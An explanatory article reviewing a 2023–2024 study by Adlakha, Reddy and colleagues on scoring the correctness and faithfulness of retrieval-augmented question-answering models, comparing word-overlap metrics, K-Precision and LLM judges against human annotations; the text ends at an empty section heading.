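# Correctness and faithfulness in question answering: the study by Vaibhav Adlakha, Siva Reddy and colleagues

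## What did the study set out to measure, and why were the usual scores not enough?

*Evaluating Correctness and Faithfulness of Instruction-Following Models for Question Answering* is a study of how to grade language models' answers to factual questions when the models have text to answer from. Vaibhav Adlakha, Parishad BehnamGhader, Xing Han Lu, Nicholas Meade and Siva Reddy first posted it in July 2023 and published it in May 2024 in *Transactions of the Association for Computational Linguistics*, a journal of language-processing research. All five worked at McGill University and at Mila, an AI institute in Montreal. Reddy supervised the doctorates of the other four, according to McGill NLP's *People* page and BehnamGhader's *About Me*.

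The study tested instruction-following models, which are language models trained to carry out tasks that users describe in ordinary language. Each model received an instruction, a question and a few Wikipedia passages selected by a search component called the retriever. This setup is known as retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), and Bing Chat was a familiar example in 2023. Such models tend to reply in full sentences and add information nobody asked for, while the reference answers in the test datasets, written by annotators, are often only two or three words long.

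Adlakha and colleagues wanted to judge every response on correctness and faithfulness. A response is correct if it is accurate and meets the need behind the question, and faithful if the supplied passages state or imply everything in it. People can judge both, but slowly, so the researchers also looked for automatic scores that agree with human judgments of each.

### Scores built for short answers

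The standard scores compare words. A program puts the response and the reference answer into lower case, deletes punctuation and the articles *a*, *an* and *the*, and cuts what remains into tokens, which here means words. Exact match (EM) is 1 if the two texts are then identical and 0 otherwise. F1 gives partial credit. If the texts share n tokens, precision P is n divided by the number of tokens in the response, recall R is n divided by the number in the reference answer, and F1 is their harmonic mean:

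F1 = 2PR / (P + R) = 2n / (response tokens + reference tokens)

When a question has several reference answers, the response is scored against each and keeps the highest score. Bulian, Buck and colleagues (2022) set out this rule formally in *Tomayto, Tomahto. Beyond Token-level Answer Equivalence for Question Answering Evaluation*. It is still in use, and *BOS Summary* (2026) applies it to QuAC, a dataset of questions asked in conversation.

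Both scores, exact match and F1, go back to *SQuAD* (Rajpurkar, Zhang and colleagues, 2016), a reading test with more than 100,000 questions. Even on that test, they slightly underrated people's answers. When one annotator's answers were scored against the others', people got only 77.0% on exact match and 86.8% on F1. Most of the mismatches came from including or leaving out inessential phrases, as when one person answered "monsoon trough" and another "movement of the monsoon trough".

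Reddy had already met this problem in *CoQA*, a 2018 dataset of 127,000 conversational questions about text passages that he released with Chen and Manning. They made F1 the main score because they judged it better suited than exact match to free-form answers. F1 was workable because annotators wrote each answer by highlighting a stretch of the passage and editing it, and the answers averaged 2.7 words. But for the question "did Jenny like her new room?" the annotators' answers included "she loved it" and "yes", which are both acceptable but share no words. Reddy and colleagues called scoring such answers a hard problem and left it outside the scope of their paper.

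Four years later, Adlakha, Dhuliawala and colleagues (2022), again including Reddy, built *TopiOCQA*, a conversational dataset with longer answers, and again reported F1. Their best system scored 55.8, which was 14.2 points below humans. GPT-3, given no passages or worked examples, scored 38.2 points below humans, but F1 can't show how much of that gap came from wrong answers and how much from wording.

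Systems fine-tuned on a dataset learn to answer in its style, which hides the weakness of exact match and F1. An instruction-following model that has seen none of the dataset's answers has not learned that style, so it may answer in full sentences. The study's running example is the question "Where are One Direction from?", with "London, England" as the reference answer. The model's response begins "One Direction are from London, England". Two of these six tokens are in the reference answer, so precision is 2/6, recall is 2/2 and F1 is 0.5. Exact match is 0. The whole response, which goes on to name a second place, gets an F1 of 0.36, which corresponds to two matching tokens out of nine.

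| Response | EM | F1 | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| London, England | 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| One Direction are from London, England | 0 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| The whole response, with the second place | 0 | 0.36 | 1.00 |
| London, Ontario (an invented wrong answer) | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

The last row is worrying because a short wrong answer gets the same F1 score as a correct sentence and a higher one than the full correct response. Recall separates the wrong answer from the correct ones because it doesn't penalize extra words, and Adlakha, Reddy and colleagues proposed it as the score for correctness.

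To evaluate each score, Adlakha, Reddy and colleagues compared it with human verdicts using rank correlation, which measures how far two lists put the same items in the same order. Spearman's ρ replaces every value with its rank, gives tied items the average of the ranks they would have occupied, and correlates the ranks. Kendall's τ takes the number of pairs of responses that both lists order the same way, subtracts the number they order in opposite ways, and divides by the number of pairs, which the variant used here (τ-b) adjusts for ties. Both measures run from −1 to 1, though the paper prints them multiplied by 100. Human verdicts of "correct" and "incorrect" produce many ties, so a high value means that responses people accepted mostly scored higher than responses they rejected. The researchers correlated scores for individual responses because four models are too few for a meaningful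 correlation between rankings of models.

### True but unsupported

The second place in the One Direction response is Mullingar, in Ireland. The claim is true, but it is not in the passage the model received. Exact match, F1 and recall compare the response only with the reference answer, so they cannot show that part of the response is missing from the passage. Adlakha and colleagues class the response as correct but only partially faithful.

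In the study, correctness covers only the part of a response that addresses the user's need. A model asked for the capital of Canada has to convey that it is Ottawa. If it adds that Ottawa has 1,017,449 inhabitants, that figure doesn't affect correctness, only faithfulness, which depends on whether the passage supports it. Faithfulness is not directly connected to truth. A response that repeats an error in its passage is still faithful, while the remark about Mullingar is true but unfaithful.

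Reddy's group had already defined faithfulness formally. Dziri, Kamalloo and colleagues (2022), in *FaithDial*, call an utterance faithful to a body of knowledge if some non-empty part of that knowledge entails it, meaning that the utterance cannot be false while that part is true. They applied this definition to Wizard of Wikipedia, a collection of conversations in which one person answers another with the help of Wikipedia snippets. Only 20.9% of the answering speakers' turns were faithful. In one unfaithful turn, the speaker said "I absolutely love to surf", although the snippet only explained what surfing is. Dziri and colleagues had workers rewrite the unfaithful turns as responses from a bot that must admit when its snippet does not contain the answer. In a check of 500 rewritten responses, 94.4% were faithful. In a 2026 profile by IIIT Hyderabad, Reddy said that his group had flagged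 hallucination, the production of unsupported statements, before ChatGPT came out. *FaithDial* did appear first, in April 2022, and ChatGPT followed that November.

Adlakha, Reddy and colleagues give three reasons for penalizing a true statement that the supplied passage doesn't support. First, checking every extra fact against the world would require a complete and reliable record of facts, whereas the passage is already at hand. Second, readers can trace a supported statement to its source, which helps them decide whether to trust it. Third, a passage is easier to update than a model's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, because what a model has stored there is hard to inspect and change. If Ottawa's population changes, someone can edit the text, and a model that keeps to its passages will give the new figure, while one that answers from its parameters may go on giving the old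 one. The argument is strongest for facts that change, and for settings where the supplied text is meant to be the authority, such as a company's own documents. It is weaker when a fan asks where a band comes from, because hearing about Mullingar does very little harm.

To measure faithfulness, Adlakha and colleagues proposed K-Precision, a counterpart to recall that gives the share of the response's tokens that appear in the passage. Their definition of faithfulness also included declining to answer when the passage is irrelevant.

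### Questions, models and passages

The tests used three datasets of questions that can be answered from Wikipedia. Natural Questions consists of queries that people typed into Google. HotpotQA has questions that require combining information from at least two passages. TopiOCQA, which Adlakha led, consists of conversations between a questioner who could see only article and section titles and an answerer who could read the full text. A typical conversation moves through about four articles in a dozen or so turns. The study used the validation portion of each dataset because the test portions are hidden.

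| Dataset | Questions | Average length of reference answer (words) | Passages to search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 3,610 | 2.16 | 21 million |
| HotpotQA | 7,405 | 2.46 | 5.2 million |
| TopiOCQA | 2,514 | 10.98 | 25.7 million |

Annotators find it easier to write short reference answers consistently, but users prefer longer answers. Adlakha and colleagues treat this mismatch as a realistic part of the test.

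The four models date from 2022 and 2023, and newer systems have long since replaced them.

- Flan-T5, from Google, has 11 billion parameters. Its developers trained it on more than 1,800 tasks, over 200 of them question answering.
- Alpaca, from Stanford, is a 7-billion-parameter version of Meta's LLaMA, trained on demonstrations that GPT-3 had generated.
- GPT-3.5 turbo is an OpenAI model. The company has not published exactly what it trained the model on.
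- Llama-2 chat, from Meta, is again a 7-billion-parameter model. Meta started it on instruction data similar to Flan-T5's and then trained it on dialogue.

Flan-T5's training tasks included the training questions of both Natural Questions and HotpotQA. On those two datasets it had practised the kind of question and also the clipped style of the reference answers, which is a large advantage under exact match and F1. TopiOCQA is a fairer comparison. It was in none of the instruction-training collections, and it came out after September 2021, where GPT-3.5's knowledge stops. (Even so, its conversations mostly open with a question taken from Natural Questions.)

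Every model got the same prompt. It opened with "Please answer the following question given the following passages", continued with the title and text of each passage, and ended with the question and a cue to answer. For TopiOCQA, the conversation so far replaced the question. The prompt contained no worked examples, so nothing in it showed a model how long an answer should be.

The passages came from versions of Dense Passage Retrieval chosen to suit each dataset. This method turns the question and each passage into lists of numbers and ranks the passages by how well the lists match. The version for HotpotQA, for instance, searches in steps, using what it has already found to look for the next passage. Models received eight passages for Natural Questions and HotpotQA and four for TopiOCQA, where the conversation history took up part of the limited space. For comparison, the researchers also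 tested FiD, a much smaller system with 220 million parameters, fine-tuned separately on each dataset. FiD was at a disadvantage in size, but it had the advantages of fine-tuning and being able to read up to 100 passages at once.

### What changed between 2023 and 2024

The study has two versions, and the published one has better human evidence. For the first, *Evaluating Correctness and Faithfulness of Instruction-Following Models for Question Answering* (2023), the authors themselves judged the correctness of 900 responses, which came from three of the models answering 100 questions from each dataset. The human evaluation did not include Llama-2. The authors did not know which model wrote which response, but people who propose a new score should preferably not also supply the judgments used to support it.

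For the journal version, the authors hired four graduate students in language processing and added Llama-2. The students judged 1,200 responses for correctness and 600 for faithfulness, for a total of 1,800. The first version's total of 900 left out a separate set of 405 judged for faithfulness, so the real increase was a little over a third. Two students judged each response, and a third opinion settled disagreements. The two agreed on correctness 92.42% of the time, almost the same as the authors' own 92.7%, which gives some reassurance about the earlier judgments. McGill NLP has released the responses and the human annotations.

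The researchers also changed the limit on response length. In 2023 they cut every response off at 50 tokens, but for the published version they allowed the three open models up to 500 and set no limit for GPT-3.5. On Natural Questions, Llama-2's recall then rose from 52.37% to 59.28% while its F1 fell from 11.85% to 9.78%, and the other two datasets show the same pattern. The higher limit is probably the cause, because a longer response is more likely to include the words of the reference answer, and recall, unlike F1, does not penalize the other words.

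The claims also became more cautious. According to the 2023 abstract, instruction-following models sometimes outperform fine-tuned ones on correctness, but the 2024 abstract describes their performance as comparable. The authors also removed a sentence from the 2023 introduction that suggested a model strong on both correctness and faithfulness could count as "useful and safe" for people seeking information. That sentence was their only link between the measurements and safety.

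## Which automatic scores agree with people about whether an answer is correct?

To find out, Adlakha and colleagues had the four graduate students grade all four models' responses to 100 questions from each dataset. The researchers used only questions for which the retriever had found the gold passage, which the dataset treats as containing the answer, so that they could attribute wrong responses to the model rather than the retriever. The students saw the question, the reference answer and the response, but not the model's name.

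The students accepted 961 responses and rejected 239. They agreed 92.42% of the time, but two people who each accepted four in five responses at random would agree 68% of the time. Fleiss' kappa, which corrects for this chance agreement, was still good at 76.4%.

| Average score | 961 correct responses | 239 incorrect responses |
|---|---|---|
| Exact match | 0.22 | 0.00 |
| F1 | 0.45 | 0.10 |
| Recall | 0.85 | 0.23 |
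| GPT-4 as judge | 0.89 | 0.13 |

The last row shows the scores from an LLM judge, a language model prompted to grade another model's response. The judge answers yes or no, so its average score is the share of responses it accepted. GPT-4 accepted 89% of the correct responses and 13% of the incorrect ones. Exact match gave a 1 to only one incorrect response, but also to only 22% of the correct ones.

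The researchers counted an F1 score of 0.5 or more as acceptance. They report that F1 accepts 39% of the correct responses, but also that its false-negative rate, the share of correct responses it rejects, is 39%. At least one figure is wrong, because the two shares must add up to 100%. The median F1 of the correct responses was 0.33, so at least half of them fell below the threshold. The false-negative rate must therefore be about 61%, and the misprint makes F1 look much better than it was.

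### Why F1 rejects correct answers

Adlakha and colleagues then sorted the 448 correct responses with an F1 of 0.3 or less by the reason for the low score. In 60.81% of cases, the response was more elaborate than the reference answer. For example, one HotpotQA question asks at what theater the composer and lyricist of the musical *Big Fish* is a residential artist. The reference answer is "Ars Nova Theater". Alpaca replied with a full sentence that named the composer, the theater and New York City. Three of its 20 tokens match the reference answer, so F1 is 0.26 even though recall is 1.

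Open-ended questions came next, at 10.81%, and recall doesn't help much with them. Asked what the Watergate scandal was, Flan-T5 called it a political scandal involving the Nixon administration that led to Nixon's resignation. The reference answer describes "clandestine and often illegal activities" by members of the administration. The two answers share four tokens, two of which are "was" and "of", so recall is only 0.27.

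Recall also gives mixed results in the smaller categories. When a question asks for all the states in the north-east of the USA and each reference answer names one state, a response that lists several gets full recall. But a response that names two songs when the reference answer lists five or six gets low recall, even if it would satisfy the user.

(The percentages don't quite belong to the 448 responses, since no whole number out of 448 gives 60.81%. But 180 out of 296 does, and 296 is the number of such cases that Adlakha and colleagues give in an appendix to their preprint. The breakdown probably comes from an earlier, smaller set.)

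According to the same appendix, GPT-4 rejected only 70 of those 296 responses, most commonly because the questions were open-ended. The prompt published by McGill NLP partly explains this. Its instructions were to answer no if any specific detail of the reference answer was missing, to allow extra information, and to check for contradictions. This is close to measuring recall, but it allows for paraphrase. When asked about the animals of the Great Victoria Desert, Flan-T5 answered "lizard", while the reference answer listed ten species. People accepted Flan-T5's answer, perhaps generously, but GPT-4 rejected it.

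### How closely each score follows the human verdicts

The main comparison uses the rank correlations described earlier, multiplied by 100. It includes BEM, a classifier that Bulian and colleagues trained on human judgments to predict whether two answers to a question are equivalent.

| Score | Spearman's ρ | Kendall's τ |
|---|---|---|
| Exact match | 27.3 | 27.3 |
| F1 | 47.3 | 40.2 |
| BEM | 53.7 | 43.9 |
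| Recall | 60.0 | 55.6 |
| GPT-3.5 as judge | 61.4 | 61.4 |
| GPT-4 as judge | 67.5 | 67.5 |

In three rows, ρ and τ are equal because exact match and the two judges give only yes or no, as people did. When the human judgments and the scores each take only two values, both coefficients reduce to the same calculation from four counts: responses that people and the score both accept, that both reject, that only people accept, and that only the score accepts.

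Graded scores are at a disadvantage in this comparison. A score that gives every response a different value can't correlate perfectly with people's yes/no judgments, which are full of ties, even if it ranks every correct response above every incorrect one. If people accept a share p of the responses, the highest Spearman correlation that a score without ties can reach is √(3p(1 − p)). Here p is 0.80, so the maximum is about 69, whereas a yes/no judge can reach 100. BEM's scores hardly ever tie, so its 53.7 should be compared with a maximum of about 69.

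Another way to compare the scores is by how often a randomly chosen correct response scores higher than a randomly chosen incorrect one, counting ties as half. Calculated from the published figures, this is about 89% for BEM and 88% for GPT-4. BEM isn't necessarily the better grader, since it still needs a cut-off and this measure penalizes yes/no verdicts like GPT-4's. But the correlations exaggerate GPT-4's advantage over BEM. Recall's lead over BEM may also be partly due to ties, because so many responses have a recall of exactly 1.

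Adlakha and colleagues used recall for their large experiments, even though GPT-4's scores correlated better with human judgments. They had 13,529 questions and five systems to grade, and paying OpenAI for that many judgments was expensive. They also cited evidence that LLM judges have systematic biases. Recall is free, and anyone can check how a score was calculated.

### FiD and GPT-3.5 change places

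Which system ranks highest depends on the score used, because FiD, the small system fine-tuned on each dataset, answers in the style of the reference answers and GPT-3.5 does not.

| Dataset | FiD, exact match | GPT-3.5, exact match | FiD, recall | GPT-3.5, recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 46.57 | 1.41 | 54.45 | 57.98 |
| HotpotQA | 48.43 | 5.66 | 60.55 | 66.77 |
| TopiOCQA | 36.48 | 2.70 | 61.64 | 67.39 |

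The paper reports GPT-3.5's leads in recall as 6.48%, 10.27% and 9.33%. These are relative differences, equal to 3.5, 6.2 and 5.8 percentage points.

Leads of that size may be inflated, because recall favours long responses and GPT-3.5's are longer than FiD's. The published human study included no responses from FiD, so it does not show whether recall treats terse and wordy systems evenly. But the preprint's appendix gives human scores for FiD on 100 questions from each dataset. People accepted 82%, 77% and 75% of its answers on Natural Questions, HotpotQA and TopiOCQA, against 93%, 82% and 88% for GPT-3.5. The automatic scores on the same questions also put GPT-3.5 ahead, but by different margins.

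| GPT-3.5's lead over FiD, in points | People | Recall | GPT-4 as judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 11 | 14.3 | 17 |
| HotpotQA | 5 | 10.1 | 11 |
| TopiOCQA | 13 | 15.9 | 27 |

Recall inflated GPT-3.5's lead by three to five points, which is about as much as its entire lead on the full Natural Questions set and most of its lead on HotpotQA. The size of the inflation is uncertain with only 100 questions per dataset, but recall inflated the lead on all three datasets. GPT-3.5 also led in the human scores, so the conclusion that instruction-following models can compete with fine-tuned ones still holds, though the exact margins in recall are not very reliable.

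GPT-4 inflated the lead even more, so its higher correlation does not mean that it is fairer between systems. Its strict prompt may be the cause. TopiOCQA's reference answers average 11 words, and a short answer will often leave out some detail that GPT-4 was instructed to look for.

Recall also counts matching words regardless of what the sentence means. If the reference answer is "London, England", the response "One Direction are not from London, England" gets full recall. Adlakha and colleagues acknowledge this problem but reply that question-answering models rarely deny things. That is a fair defence when the answer is a name or a date and nobody is trying to game the score. But it doesn't cover a response that names three cities without committing to any of them, which also gets full recall if one of the three is right.

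### Language models as judges

Two months before the study first appeared, Kamalloo, Dziri and colleagues (2023) published *Evaluating Open-Domain Question Answering in the Era of Large Language Models*, which compared 12 systems on 301 questions from Natural Questions. In the most striking case, InstructGPT, a relative of GPT-3.5 that answered without passages or worked examples, scored 12.6% on exact match, but people accepted 71.4% of its answers. With 12 systems, they could also correlate each score's ranking of the systems with the human ranking. Kendall's τ was 0.23 for exact match, 0.37 for F1, 0.70 for BEM and 0.75 for InstructGPT acting as a judge.

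Adlakha and colleagues cite work by Kamalloo and colleagues as a proposal for model-based grading, but Kamalloo's team concluded that nothing could yet replace human evaluation. Among the InstructGPT answers that people rejected, 47 contained unsupported claims. The InstructGPT judge accepted 30 of these, BEM accepted 18 and GPT-4 accepted 9. The InstructGPT judge also ranked InstructGPT without worked examples above the same model with 64 examples, while people preferred the version with examples.

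The judges have improved since then. Ho, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Reassessing Extractive QA Datasets at Scale*, graded 1,288 answers from eight models by hand and compared their grades with automatic ones. The average correlation was 0.22 for exact match, 0.40 for F1 and 0.85 for the best judge, Qwen 2.5 72B, which anyone can download. Lowering the threshold for F1 to 0.3 raised its correlation only to 0.45. They did not test recall. The judge's correlation was 0.90 on numbers but only 0.35 on job titles, because answers often listed more or fewer occupations than the reference did, and the judge accepted such differences more often than people did.

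Ho and colleagues also looked for self-preference, the bias that worried Adlakha's group, by counting how often a judge accepted its own model's answer when all six other judges rejected it. For three of the four models tested, this happened in less than 1% of the cases that exact match had marked wrong. For the smallest Llama model it was 5.8%, so their summary that there is no self-preference is a little too strong. Judges probably have less room for favouritism when there is a clear reference answer than in an open-ended task.

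Newer judges give similar results. The judge in *AMA-Bench* (2026) matched human labels on 92.67% of 300 answers, and the one in *ListQA* (2026) did so on 92.8% of 3,313 list items. *Blind Men and the Elephant* (2026) tested GPT-5.6-Sol as a judge of four frontier models and found that it agreed with people 90% to 93% of the time and ranked the models in the same order as they did. These rates are about as high as the agreement between Adlakha's two annotators, so judges have little room to improve on short factual answers.

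Some of the remaining errors are mostly in one direction, which matters more than their number. In *On the Tip of the Tongue* (2026), the judge agreed with an author's labels on 93% of 200 responses, but it mostly erred by rejecting correct ones, so it estimated the benefit of the tested method at 20.1 points when the labels implied 23.1. In *Unjamming Deferrals* (2026), an evaluation of a policy assistant for students, GPT-5.4 instead graded correctness more generously than people did, and its agreement with them was barely better than chance (kappa 0.144). Answers about policies are harder to grade than names and dates, and a judge that works well on trivia may need checking again on other kinds of questions.

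*Judging Against the Reference* (2026) replaced reference answers with different ones and asked judge models to grade against the replacements. The judges tended to follow their own knowledge when it conflicted with the reference, but this problem almost disappeared when the replacement matched that knowledge. Relying on their own knowledge could be useful when a reference answer is wrong, but it is a problem when the facts have changed since the judge was trained. Recall avoids this problem because it only compares the answer with the reference.

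Recent evidence of a different kind also supports recall. In *How retriever redundancy and diversity impact RAG effectiveness*, Ross, van der Vegt and colleagues (2026) scored 171,228 answers to questions about fictional events. As the models received more documents, their answers grew longer and exact match and F1 fell, while recall stayed close to the verdicts of an LLM judge. The study had no human labels, and the judge was told to accept any answer that included the reference answer, so some of the agreement came from the instructions. Ross and colleagues still used the judge for their main results. Cost is now a much weaker argument for recall, because the judge was an open model and graded more than twice as many answers as Adlakha's five systems had produced.

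F1 can still change greatly when a system's knowledge does not. In *Exploring Cross-Scenario Generality of Agentic Memory Systems* (2026), one model's average F1 ranged from 18.7% to 52.9% across three answering prompts. Overlap scores can still rank systems well under favourable conditions. In *CUS-QA* (2025), several of them correlated above 0.85 with human judgments of whole systems on text questions, where many answers were names. For individual answers, LLM judges agreed with people more closely than overlap scores did, with correlations of about 0.6 to 0.8.

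LLM judges are now the most common choice. Ilia and Aziz (2026), in *A Tale of Two Error Categories*, surveyed 67 papers on uncertainty in generated text and found LLM judges in 26, word-overlap scores in 19 and exact or fuzzy matching in 14. For search questions, *Self-Retrospection Distillation* (2026) uses exact match first and sends only the misses to a judge, which is sensible because exact match almost never accepts a wrong answer. *Memory in the LLM Era* (2026) uses the judge only as a supplement to F1 and another overlap score. Of the 61 papers in Ilia and Aziz's survey that graded answers automatically, only 14 checked the grades against human judgments.

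## How can one tell whether an answer stays within its passage?

A score for faithfulness has to compare the response with the passage instead of the reference answer. Researchers working on dialogue already had such a score. Knowledge-F1 (K-F1), which Shuster and colleagues used in 2021, is ordinary F1 with the passage in place of the reference answer. If a response of r tokens shares n tokens with a passage of k tokens, then

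K-F1 = 2n / (r + k)

K-Precision = n / r

K-F1 penalizes a response for whatever it leaves out of the passage, so a good short answer scores low when the passage is long. Passages for Natural Questions are about 100 tokens long, so a two-word answer copied from its passage gets 4/102, or about 4 on a scale of 0 to 100. A rambling response of 20 tokens, only half of them in the passage, gets 20/120, or about 17. Adlakha and colleagues argue that the comparison should only check whether the passage contains the response, so K-Precision ignores how much of the passage the response leaves out.

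The difference is very large in practice. In the preprint's human evaluation, people judged 47 of Flan-T5's HotpotQA responses and found all of them fully supported by the passages. Adlakha and colleagues report in an appendix that those responses averaged 95.7 on K-Precision but 3.0 on K-F1. GPT-3.5, which people rated slightly lower, scored 15.9 on K-F1.

### What people found

For the published version, the four graduate students who graded correctness also graded faithfulness. This time the models received only the gold passages. The students saw all four models' responses to 50 questions from each dataset, 600 responses in total. They first decided whether the passage was relevant to the question, and then whether it supported the response fully, partially or not at all.

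The researchers dropped the responses whose passages the students had marked as irrelevant, which left 544. The students found 464 of these (85.3%) fully supported, 49 (9%) partially supported and 31 (5.7%) not supported at all.

The students agreed with each other on 86.33% of the original 600, with a Fleiss' kappa of 70.57%. Agreement on the 544 may have been weaker, because "fully" was such a common verdict that two people answering at random in the same proportions would agree 74% of the time. If the students agreed on 86% of the 544 as well, kappa would be only about 48%. Some of the human verdicts are therefore probably unreliable, which limits how closely any automatic score can match them.

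To compare the scores, Adlakha and colleagues counted only "fully" as faithful and put the other 80 responses together as unfaithful.

| Score | What it does | Spearman's ρ (×100) |
|---|---|---|
| K-F1 | F1 between response and passage | −10.3 |
| K-F1++ | K-F1 after removing the question's words from the response | −5.5 |
| FaithCritic | Classifier trained to detect hallucination in dialogue | 11.3 |
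| BERTScore precision | Matches each token of the response to the most similar one in the passage | 23.1 |
| GPT-3.5 as judge | Answers yes or no | 23.9 |
| Q² | Generates questions from the response and checks the answers against the passage | 28.9 |
| K-Precision++ | K-Precision after removing the question's words from the response | 43.6 |
| K-Precision | Share of the response's tokens found in the passage | 49.8 |
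| GPT-4 as judge | Answers yes or no | 55.0 |

K-F1 is misleading here because it tends to score unfaithful responses higher than faithful ones. K-F1++, a variant that ignores the question's words, comes from Chiesurin and colleagues (2023), whose *The Dangers of Trusting Stochastic Parrots* warned that GPT-3 could sound trustworthy while departing from its passages. Removing the question's words didn't fix K-F1, and it made K-Precision worse.

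The weak result for GPT-3.5 is more surprising, since its correlation as a judge of correctness was 61.4. But judging correctness mostly means looking for a short reference answer in the response. To judge faithfulness, GPT-3.5 had to check every claim in the response against the passage, a much longer text, and answer no if any specific detail was neither stated there nor possible to infer from it.

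Adlakha and colleagues call even GPT-4's correlation only moderate. As with correctness, the yes/no human verdicts limit the correlation a graded score can reach. With 85.3% of the responses faithful, a score without ties could reach at most about 61, so K-Precision's 49.8 is better than it first looks. Judging from its two published correlations, K-Precision scores a random faithful response above a random unfaithful one roughly nine times in ten, counting ties as half. It is therefore fairly good at ranking responses, but the study gives no cut-off for deciding whether a particular response is faithful.

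GPT-4's five-point lead is also less certain than it looks, because only 80 responses were unfaithful. But GPT-4 also led in the preprint's smaller evaluation of 405 responses, by 50.5 to 46.5.

### A wrong answer that scores 82

One HotpotQA question asks which 2008 documentary, *Pond Hockey* or *I.O.U.S.A.*, delves into fiscal issues. One of the two gold passages explains that *I.O.U.S.A.* is about the US national debt, and the other that *Pond Hockey* is about the changing culture of pond hockey. Alpaca answered *Pond Hockey*, but correctly added that *I.O.U.S.A.* focuses on the national debt.

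The answer is wrong and the passages don't support it, but its K-Precision is 82.35 because 14 of its 17 tokens, not counting punctuation and articles, appear in the passages. Only "delves", "into" and "issues" are missing.

| Response | Do the passages support it? | K-Precision |
|---|---|---|
| I.O.U.S.A. | Yes | 100 |
| Pond Hockey | No | 100 |
| I.O.U.S.A. delves into fiscal issues | Yes | 40 |
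| Alpaca's actual response | Not fully | 82 |

K-Precision checks whether an answer's words appear in the passage but ignores how the passage connects them. It can't detect when a model picks the wrong name from its passage, and it penalizes a correct answer that borrows its wording from the question. K-Precision++, which removes the question's words, does worse on this example. Every word of Alpaca's false sentence appears in the question, so K-Precision++ would delete the sentence and give the remaining ten words a perfect 100. Both LLM judges rejected the response.

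K-Precision works better when a model invents something. Asked when graphite replaced lead in pencils, Flan-T5 answered "1835", although according to the passage pencils had never contained lead. The answer scored 0 on K-Precision, but one of the LLM judges accepted it.

Both LLM judges also missed a subtler error. GPT-3.5 gave the cruising speed of dragonflies as 10–15 miles per hour, but the figure in the passage was about 9.9. The response scored 73 on K-Precision. People marked it as not fully faithful, which was strict, since most of it was right.

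According to Adlakha and colleagues, responses with no support were generally short, made-up answers like "1835". Partially supported responses mostly kept to the words of the passage but changed some details. These are harder to detect by counting words, and they made up 49 of the 80 unfaithful responses.

BERTScore, by contrast, compares numerical representations of words, so words that are merely related raise the score. The F1 version of BERTScore scored "1835" at 76.2, just below the 78.6 average for Flan-T5's fully supported HotpotQA responses.

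### Did the models "often hallucinate"?

On the full datasets, again with gold passages, Flan-T5 had the highest K-Precision. Its lead was wide except on HotpotQA, where Alpaca came within five points.

| Dataset | Flan-T5 | Alpaca | GPT-3.5 | Llama-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 94.0 | 69.4 | 65.5 | 69.4 |
| HotpotQA | 92.1 | 87.1 | 81.4 | 75.8 |
| TopiOCQA | 86.4 | 66.8 | 69.6 | 65.4 |

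The abstract says that instruction-following models "often hallucinate in their responses". The table doesn't show how often, because it gives the average share of a response's words that appear in the passage, not the share of answers that are faithful. A fully faithful response can lose a third of its score by using verbs and connecting words that aren't in the passage, so GPT-3.5's score on Natural Questions doesn't mean that a third of its answers were hallucinated.

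The students found some unsupported content in 14.7% of responses. That rate would be serious in a medical assistant, but "often" is a strong word for it, especially since the "partially" rating covers small slips. The rate might have been higher with retrieved passages, which are frequently irrelevant, but they did not judge faithfulness in that setting.

Irrelevant passages probably explain some of the low scores on Natural Questions. A keyword search using the question and the reference answer matched the dataset to its gold passages, and people found 11 of the 50 passages in the preprint's sample irrelevant. A model can hardly stay within a passage that doesn't address the question, unless it declines to answer.

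K-Precision also tends to rise with the length of the passage, because a longer text contains more different words that a response can match by chance. Adlakha and colleagues describe the metric as unaffected by passage length, but this is true only of its formula. With eight retrieved passages instead of one gold passage, GPT-3.5's K-Precision on Natural Questions rose from 65.5 to 81.5, even though the eight included the gold passage for only 37% of questions. GPT-3.5 may also have used the additional passages properly, but K-Precision values are still hard to compare between systems that receive different amounts of text.

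The preprint's appendix gives both human scores and K-Precision for the same responses from three of the models, so the ranking can be checked directly. A rating of "partially" counts as half in the human scores.

| Dataset (questions) | Score | Flan-T5 | GPT-3.5 | Alpaca |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions (39) | People | 92.3 | 88.5 | 83.3 |
| | K-Precision | 96.2 | 76.5 | 80.6 |
| HotpotQA (47) | People | 100.0 | 96.8 | 93.6 |
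| | K-Precision | 95.7 | 84.7 | 87.6 |
| TopiOCQA (49) | People | 93.9 | 88.8 | 79.6 |
| | K-Precision | 91.9 | 80.8 | 77.8 |

People also ranked Flan-T5 first on all three datasets, but only by three to five points over GPT-3.5, compared with 11 to 20 points on K-Precision. With so few questions, the leads in the human ratings amount to 1.5, 1.5 and 2.5 responses, which could easily be chance. K-Precision also ranks Alpaca above GPT-3.5 on Natural Questions and HotpotQA, while people preferred GPT-3.5 on both. So K-Precision correlates reasonably well with human judgments of individual responses, but it can rank models in the wrong order when they differ in style.

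### Is there a trade-off with correctness?

Adlakha and colleagues conclude that the models trade off correctness against faithfulness, since GPT-3.5 and Llama-2 beat Flan-T5 on correctness but fall well behind it on faithfulness. Measured by recall and K-Precision, this holds on Natural Questions and TopiOCQA but not on HotpotQA, where Flan-T5 has both the highest K-Precision and the highest recall (71.3, against 69.8 for Llama-2 and 66.8 for GPT-3.5). Flan-T5's training on HotpotQA questions probably helped, but it had also trained on Natural Questions, where the other two models still had higher recall.

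Alpaca doesn't fit the pattern either. It has the lowest recall on every dataset, with little gain in K-Precision. On Natural Questions, its K-Precision is the same as Llama-2's, but its recall is ten points lower.

The way the two scores are calculated could by itself produce an apparent trade-off. Extra words never lower recall, but they lower K-Precision whenever they aren't in the passage. If one model answers "London, England" and another gives the same answer in a full sentence, they are equally correct and may be equally faithful, but the second will often have lower K-Precision. Flan-T5's answers are short and those of GPT-3.5 and Llama-2 are long, so length explains part of the difference in their scores.

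The human scores in the preprint give little support to the idea of a general trade-off. People judged GPT-3.5 both more correct and more faithful than Alpaca on all three datasets. The comparison between GPT-3.5 and Flan-T5 comes closest to a trade-off on TopiOCQA, where people accepted 88% of GPT-3.5's answers as correct against 77% of Flan-T5's, but rated Flan-T5 five points higher on faithfulness. Those five points correspond to the 2.5 responses mentioned above.

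### Longer answers and newer judges

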